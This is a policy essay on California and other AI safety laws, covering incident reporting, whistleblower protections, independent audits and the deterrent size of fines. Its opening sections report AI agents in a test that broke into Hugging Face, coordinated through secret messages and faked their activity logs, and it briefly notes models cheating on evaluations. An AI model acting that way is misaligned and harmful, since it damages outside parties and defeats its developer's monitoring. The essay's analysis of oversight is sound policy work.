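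Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI gave access to two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a more alarming account in late August. The agents had left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

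Nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited, although it fell on a company that had no part in the test. Because OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, it could set limits on the outside investigators. It restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator would ask those questions first, and the California Attorney General's investigation into the attack may answer some of them.

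At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. News coverage, including KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, generally treated the matter as settled.

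Since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, only the deception category could apply, and it is unclear whether it did. When Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July, they could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to bring out hacking skill rather than deception. They considered a materially greater catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. An intrusion with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk to some degree.

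The August findings strengthen the case that OpenAI had to report. Faked logs are a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring, and they became public only after Snow had spoken. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also expressly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. The dispute is therefore about whether hundreds of agents coordinating a break-in makes a billion-dollar attack materially more likely, and a reasonable official could still say no. But if lawyers can disagree about this even after an outside investigation, the definition is a poor trigger for a report due within 15 days.

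State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since the bill's definition listed models acting on their own without a user's request. But that definition too required the incident to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument.

Voluntary disclosure worked in part. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But it failed at least once, when the public learned from Reuters rather than from OpenAI that the company's agents had hijacked a German website months earlier, in May.

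### Missing events or flooding the regulator

AB 1 would change the definition to make loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 reportable, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The change would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, CalMatters reporter Kate Wolffe writes in *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

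Adding loss-of-control incidents to the list of reportable incidents directly fixes the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Lowering the threshold has much wider effects, because safety frameworks and model reports depend on the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would have to explain how it manages the risk that an autonomous cyberattack kills one hospital patient, as well as the risk of mass casualties. There may be good reasons to require that, but it demands more of developers than reporting additional incidents. Legislators who only wanted better incident reports could change the list without changing the definition.

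The opposite danger is that the state receives more reports than it can use. Arnold and Llerena write that METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt counted as a loss of control, developers might file thousands of reports a year. American banks must report suspicious transactions and face heavy fines for missing one, so they file millions of reports a year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how such fines can push banks to report so much that investigators can no longer pick out the cases that matter.

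Frontier AI is still far from that point. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in the months before December 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost. A small expert team could read that many reports carefully. For now, missing a serious event seems to be the much greater danger.

Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting duty on what officials would learn from an event. Developers would report surprises, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security. The reports would be brief, with heavier demands only in the worst cases, and an agency could adjust the categories as it learns. But a company can always say an event did not surprise it. A factual trigger, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission, would leave less room for argument. That trigger would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not a model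 that quietly sabotaged research inside its own company, so developers would still need to send regular summaries of less visible problems.

AB 1 sets shorter deadlines, but a company may know very little after 24 hours, and its engineers will be busy containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the event is over, at least where rapid reporting would get in the way. The one-hour rule makes sense only if the authority that receives the call can act, which is one reason AB 1 pairs the rule with emergency orders. Short deadlines also don't make companies candid about their own mistakes, which is an argument for more lenient treatment of companies that report themselves.

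### What SB 53 offers whistleblowers

SB 53 does not set up routine inspections. Its enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI. The law protects whistleblowers in two tiers.

The broader tier comes from California's existing labour law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 greatly expanded what AI employees can report under that rule by placing new legal duties on their employers. An engineer can now tell the Attorney General that the company hid a critical safety incident, broke its own framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. LawAI, an AI law think tank, regards this expansion as the act's main success on whistleblowing.

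The narrower tier protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the same protected group who has the power to investigate. Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent these reports.

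Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those accused in a report. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few employees have access to the channel, and that the act doesn't expressly prohibit it from trying.

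An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under favourable rules of proof. If a company demotes a safety researcher after she reports a danger to the Attorney General, she must show that her report probably contributed to the demotion. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. These remedies matter far more than the state's penalty for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation.

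### Who is left out

The California Assembly's analysis records that late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics saw such changes as weakening the safeguards they had asked for. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that consultants and external auditors are also excluded. The gap is serious because frontier developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so the outsiders with the best view of a developer's safety work are the least protected if they speak up about it.

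Many employees also fall outside the narrower tier. It is unclear whether "responsible for" the risk of critical safety incidents covers most of a laboratory's technical staff or only its safety team, and a court may have to decide. Even covered employees must judge whether a danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Other whistleblower laws require much less. LawAI notes in separate comments that federal law protects railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of danger to the public.

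The act does not expressly protect whistleblowers who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, it also does not protect whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI thinks this could deter people in the San Francisco Bay Area from reporting, because both members of a couple there often work in AI.

The narrow definition of an incident also weakens whistleblower protection. An OpenAI engineer who noticed the agents' irregular activity in May 2026 might have wanted to alert the state. If the activity was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI broke no law by failing to report it, so the engineer could not rely on that failure for protection. The engineer would need another ground, such as a breach of OpenAI's framework, or would have to belong to the protected group and reasonably believe that a catastrophe was a real possibility. Without legal advice,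 an employee who depends on the salary might well keep quiet.

### Proposals and evidence from other industries

Bauer-Kahan's office says AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, but gives no details in its summary of the bill. Lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk to one death or serious injury would help a great deal if it applied to employees' reports. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately in its whistleblower chapter, so legislators would have to change both definitions.

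Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department took too long, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not force these disputes into private arbitration. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

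The best-known evidence on how often insiders expose wrongdoing comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

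Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of what the government recovers from a fraud, employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many other ways. SB 53 offers no reward, and AI employees often own shares in their company, so they could lose a lot of money in a public scandal.

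These figures cover only discovered frauds, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a dangerous model, because an accountant who sees false books knows that they are illegal. AI employees do seem unusually willing to speak out. In 2026 more than 1,000 of them signed a letter calling for slower AI development, according to Mission Local, but signing an open letter is much safer than handing confidential evidence to a prosecutor. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the reports received from employees in SB 53's protected group, which should give the first indication of how many are prepared to hand over such evidence.

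## Independent audits and evaluators

Whistleblowing depends on an employee coming across a problem and being willing to risk a career over it. An outside auditor with access to the company's records actively looks for problems, and can also report that nothing is wrong. SB 53 does not provide for such an auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have required every large developer to hire one each year and send the results to the Attorney General (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislative analysis, *SB 813*, 2026), but the final law left this out.

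Without outside checks, readers can compare a company's documents with one another but not with what the company did. The Midas Project, for example, could not tell whether OpenAI had never assigned its new models to risk tiers or had done so without publishing the results. An auditor could have found out by asking for the assessments.

### Compliance, claims and safety

Audits vary widely in difficulty. The easiest kind checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs the unredacted framework, internal records such as test logs and release approvals, and staff to question, but no great skill with AI models. If the company committed in its framework to an outside test before release, the auditor can ask to see the results and their date. This kind of audit can firmly establish whether the company followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate.

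Verifying a company's claims about a model requires much deeper access. If a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor needs the raw test results, enough detail about training to tell whether the model had already seen the test questions, and the model itself, including a version without the filters that block dangerous answers.

What an outside reviewer can conclude depends on how much access the company grants. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they have to trust the company's figures.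 Even when checks confirm that a company has described its model accurately, the model may still be dangerous.

To judge whether a model is safe enough, a checker needs all of this access and a standard for acceptable risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step toward this. In it, METR made its own assessment of the risk that AI agents would go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than reviewing a report by one of those companies. Experts can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear. SB 53 leaves that decision to developers, and the governor's November report would give it to the state. A law that simply told auditors to certify models as safe would leave it to the auditors.

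### Who picks, pays and dismisses

When AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, first came up in 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures, no rules of conduct and too few resources for such complex work. The two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to build the profession before anyone has to use it, and neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

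California's SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will set the criteria and designate auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The company being assessed may pay them market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending auditors, and possible grounds include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

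The June version of the bill would have created a commission to write safety standards, including criteria for whether a model's risk was appropriate to its purpose. The final law has no commission, and the agency's main task is to decide who is fit to be a verifier. The legislature also removed a promise of legal protection for developers of certified models, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An audit now counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

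Under AB 1405, from January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law without joining a state registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not review their own work, and anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit within the past 12 months may not take part. The audit report must say whether the company followed its internal safety protocols within the audit's scope, and must list any important gaps in the auditor's access. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation.

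These rules have weak points. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year. The report goes to the company that ordered it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they report misconduct by the auditor, but not when they report something alarming they discovered about the developer, so the gap that SB 53 left for outside auditors remains.

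After the summer's incidents, the Governor of California brought the deadlines forward. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than before, and open the registry by 1 December 2027, about a year earlier. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large developer to retain an outside auditor each year from 2028 and to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor mainly checks compliance, reporting whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explaining any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.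 The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist yet for AI safety.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would require checks twice a year by federally licensed verifiers. The verifiers would examine whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

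California's AB 1 would go further and place evaluators inside large developers. The main difference from the other arrangements is that the state would assign the evaluators, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Anthropic already has a voluntary version. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". It had also just signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

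| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | the developer, if it wants one, from a list the state approves | the developer, at market rates | the developer; the state can suspend approval |
| **California AB 1405** | the developer, from the state registry | the developer | the developer; the state can strike the auditor off |
| **Illinois SB 315** | the developer | the developer | the developer, which hires anew each year |
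| **Great American AI Act (a draft)** | the developer, from federal licence-holders | the developer | the developer; the federal centre can revoke the licence |
| **California AB 1 (a bill)** | the state | not specified in the sponsor's summary | not specified in the sponsor's summary |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Anthropic |

Under every arrangement in the table with an ordinary paying client, an auditor who displeases that client can therefore lose the next contract. Economists studying another industry have tested whether this risk makes auditors less honest.

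### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with that regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team re-measured a random sample of the readings. In the second year, the assigned auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

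Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

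The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group's, a moderate effect, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The regulator mostly reserved its severe punishments, including closure, for extreme violations, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that doubling the number of government inspections in Gujarat did little to improve compliance, partly because the extra inspections went to plants at random and missed many of the worst offenders.

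The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too, most directly to compliance audits. A state could charge large developers a fee, use it to pay auditors, and assign the auditors itself. This would cost developers little more than hiring auditors themselves. AB 1 already provides for assigning evaluators, though not necessarily at random, and a draw among only two or three qualified organisations would provide little randomness. Re-checks would be easy to add, since a second auditor can read the same logs and see whether the company ran the test it promised.

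Re-checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy would work much less well for claims about what an AI model can do than for soot readings. A soot reading has a correct value and a legal limit, but two honest teams can test the same model and reach different answers because they chose different tasks or prompted it differently. Someone re-checking the work could not easily tell whether an auditor had shaded the results or used a different method, and auditors can't be paid for accuracy when nobody knows the correct answer.

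The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment alone would have been enough. False reporting was already common before the experiment, and nobody has shown that it is widespread among AI evaluators. Better incentives may therefore improve AI evaluations less, at least until audits become compulsory and unfavorable reports carry serious consequences.

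### METR's review of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of a frontier developer's claims so far examined how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

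METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

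In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because 2 is the point at which a safety policy changes what a company must do. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that Anthropic's public statement was misleading under SB 53, since the company's central estimate supported it. Only a reader with both versions could know that the public one had left out the doubt.

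METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

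Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Much of the reasoning behind this judgement is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the missing material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether any of them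 depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

These terms are much better than silence, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, since the public figures alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR is easier to trust than Anthropic because it has less reason to prefer a low number.

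It is harder to tell whether the review changed anything at Anthropic. In early November, shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have hastened this change, but Anthropic already had the same data and was close to the same conclusion.

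### Too few evaluators, too close to the companies

METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's full-time work and covered one question at one company. Illinois will soon require a yearly audit of every large developer, and the federal draft would require two. Specialists who could do the hardest parts of this work can earn far more by joining a developer.

The shortage affects some jobs more than others. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet many of its requirements by following their existing professional rules. Only a few companies are large enough to need a frontier audit. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Guaranteed demand would probably draw more people into the field, as it did in financial auditing,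 but this is unlikely to happen by 2028. In a policy framework released in June, Anthropic proposed paying evaluators with government money or from a common pool, similar to the central fund in Gujarat.

A more serious criticism is that evaluators can be captured by the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of those companies. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

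Seven weeks after Gyges wrote this, METR published a finding that contradicted Anthropic's public report, which is some evidence of independence. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the finding fitted what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already been warning in September, that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A finding that threatened a major release would be a better test. Gyges is clearly right about revocable access, because an evaluator that can lose access overnight has a reason to be careful about what it writes, even if it takes no money.

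State-assigned evaluators would largely solve that problem, though they could still grow too friendly with the people they watch. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim to review its supervision, and his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would barring them from taking a job with the developer for a year or two after their assignment ends.

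### Secrets and unsettled tests

Each evaluator with deep access adds another place where secrets can leak. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

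A leak of model weights or training methods could help a hostile government as well as a competitor. The best protection is to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own systems and let evaluators work there, which is a practical argument for embedding them. Publication is harder to make safe. If Anthropic is right that the redacted evidence would help its rivals move faster, publishing it could increase the risk METR was measuring. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to keep the evidence hidden, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. A government official with security clearance could read the full version and judge whether the redactions were justified. Mowshowitz suggests instead that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the whole report.

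The tests themselves may be the biggest weakness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, a member of METR's staff, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

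This is a strong objection to safety certificates, which would suggest far more confidence than the science allows. It barely applies to compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test even if the test is a poor one. For claims about models, Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop better methods. That would require more openness than Anthropic has been willing to allow, even for the review it invited.

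## Fines and how large they must be to deter

If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised test, the developer has little reason to act differently next time unless it is penalized. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main penalty is a fine. The standard way of judging whether a fine is large enough to deter comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats breaking the law as a choice that people make by comparing what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose.

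### Becker's condition

For a company that cares only about its average profit, a fine deters when

p × F > G

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, keeps that gain even if it is fined, and has a probability p of paying a fine F. Its average gain from breaking the rule is G − pF. A company that complies gains nothing, so the fine must exceed G/p to deter. If the state punishes one breach in five, the fine must be more than five times the gain.

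All three quantities are hard to estimate for frontier AI. The gain is mostly time. Skipping a two-week outside test saves the tester's fee, which is trivial to a large developer, and two weeks, which may be worth a great deal if a rival is about to release a similar model. The developer can only guess how many customers it would lose by releasing second, and a regulator has even less information to go on.

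A company is punished only if somebody notices the breach, the Attorney General sues and a court agrees, so the chance of punishment, p, is the product of those three chances. If they are 50, 50 and 80 percent, p is 20 percent. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence on the first. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Losing control of an agent is not necessarily illegal, so these figures don't measure p. But if they are right, outsiders had missed about two-thirds of the incidents, even though OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

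Laws set only a maximum fine, and the actual fine may be much lower. European data-protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1 percent of Meta's revenue. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a first offence that hurt nobody would probably bring a fine below the maximum.

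Becker's reasoning seems to favour rare but enormous fines, because raising the likelihood of punishment costs the state money for investigators and lawyers, while raising the fine costs it almost nothing. But a company can't pay more than it has. Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), also found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Companies may be more calculating than ordinary offenders, but the executives who make their decisions may expect to have left by the time a fine arrives.

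### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model; 30% for later violations | vetoed in 2024 |
| **New York RAISE Act, as first passed** | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | replaced before taking effect |
| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
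| **California SB 53** | $1 million per violation | in force since January 2026 |
| **California AB 1** | no amount in the sponsor's summary | introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| **Schatz-Warner bill (US Senate)** | $250,000 per violation per day | introduced on 24 September 2026 |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

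Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can fine a provider under this article only if it intentionally or negligently breached the Act's duties or refused the Commission information or access to a model. The maximum is lower than the 7 percent of revenue or €35 million that secondary sources often cite as the European limit. Those figures come from Article 99 and apply to banned practices such as social scoring.

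SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer would not have faced them merely for failing to publish a document.

The original RAISE Act's fines of $10 million and $30 million were 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the training cost at which SB 1047 would have begun to cover a model. New York's fines would therefore have matched California's for the cheapest covered model, but unlike California's, they would not have risen with training costs. The amended act cut the amounts by 90 percent.

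The Schatz-Warner bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable standards (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it. Mowshowitz summarises California's AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". How strong that enforcement is will depend largely on the bill's section on penalties.

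The base of a fine matters as much as the percentage. A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company, but it also counts revenue unrelated to AI, so Google could face a far larger fine than a specialist laboratory for the same breach. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and almost no sales would face a maximum of only €15 million. A fine set as a share of training cost avoids both problems, although it shrinks if companies learn to train equally dangerous models more cheaply.

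### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue can gain $50 million by skipping a legally required step, and the chance of punishment is 20 percent. The fine must exceed $250 million to meet Becker's condition. The table shows the maximum fines for this developer, assuming the computing power for its model cost $1 billion.

| Fine | Amount | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Chance of punishment above which it deters |
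|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | $0.2 million | none is high enough |
| **RAISE Act as first passed, first violation** | $10 million | $2 million | none is high enough |
| **Schatz-Warner bill, one violation lasting a year** | $91 million | $18 million | 55% |
| **SB 1047, first violation** | $100 million | $20 million | 50% |
| **SB 1047, later violation** | $300 million | $60 million | 17% |
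| **EU AI Act, 3% of revenue** | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 3.3% |

This developer takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Even if California caught and fined it for every breach, a fine under SB 53 would be one-fiftieth of what it gained, so better detection alone can't make the fine a deterrent. The maximum European fine would deter even if the Commission punished only one breach in 25. At a 20 percent chance of punishment, a fine of one-fifth of the maximum would still deter, but one-tenth would not.

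The example assumes that compliance is expensive. If the developer could save only $100,000 by breaking the rule, a $1 million fine with a 20 percent chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. SB 53's fines are therefore about right for duties that are cheap to fulfil, such as publishing a framework or updating it on time. They are far too small when compliance means holding back a valuable model, which is when a safety framework matters most.

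In the OpenAI case, California is also asking the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. If the developer in the example had to surrender its $50 million whenever the state caught it, the fine would need to exceed $200 million instead of $250 million. Taking away the profits without a fine would never be enough, because the company would still keep the gains from every undiscovered breach.

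### Counting violations

SB 53 sets a maximum fine per violation but does not define how to count violations. A developer that uses a model for eight months without a test its framework requires may have committed one violation, or about 250 if each day counts separately. At $1 million each, 250 violations would raise the fine in the example to the break-even point of $250 million. Under New York's amended law, 84 violations would be enough, because each one after the first can carry a fine of up to $3 million. That assumes a court would treat the later breaches in a single case as "subsequent" violations. The court might instead reserve the higher fine for a company that had already lost a case.

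A court could well reject daily counting under SB 53, because legislators who want daily fines usually say so. New York's did in one part of the RAISE Act. According to Gluck, a large developer that operates without registering its ownership and contact details with the state, or that registers false ones, owes $1,000 a day. That is a very small fine, at $365,000 a year, but it is easy to calculate. Mills's account of the Schatz-Warner bill is less clear, giving the maximum once as $250,000 per violation per day and once as $250,000 per day. For a company with ten breaches, the maximum would be ten times higher under the first version.

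How the court counts violations could matter even more in the OpenAI case. California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which caps fines at $2,500 per violation, and it wants that amount from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 loss-of-control incidents as a violation, the combined maximum would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safety practices and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion.

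California courts have accepted very high violation counts before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld a fine of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the fine at only $1,250 per violation, but the appeals court accepted roughly 240,000 violations because the company had distributed its marketing materials so widely.

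A law that sets a fine of $2,500 per violation can therefore cost a company far more than one with a $1 million fine. But per-violation fines work best against statements that reach many people. A developer that skips a safety test and tells no one may have committed only one violation. The number of violations is also very hard to predict, so a company deciding whether to skip the test can't know how large a fine it risks. Legislators could solve this by stating that each model, or each day of use, counts as a separate violation.

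### Reputation

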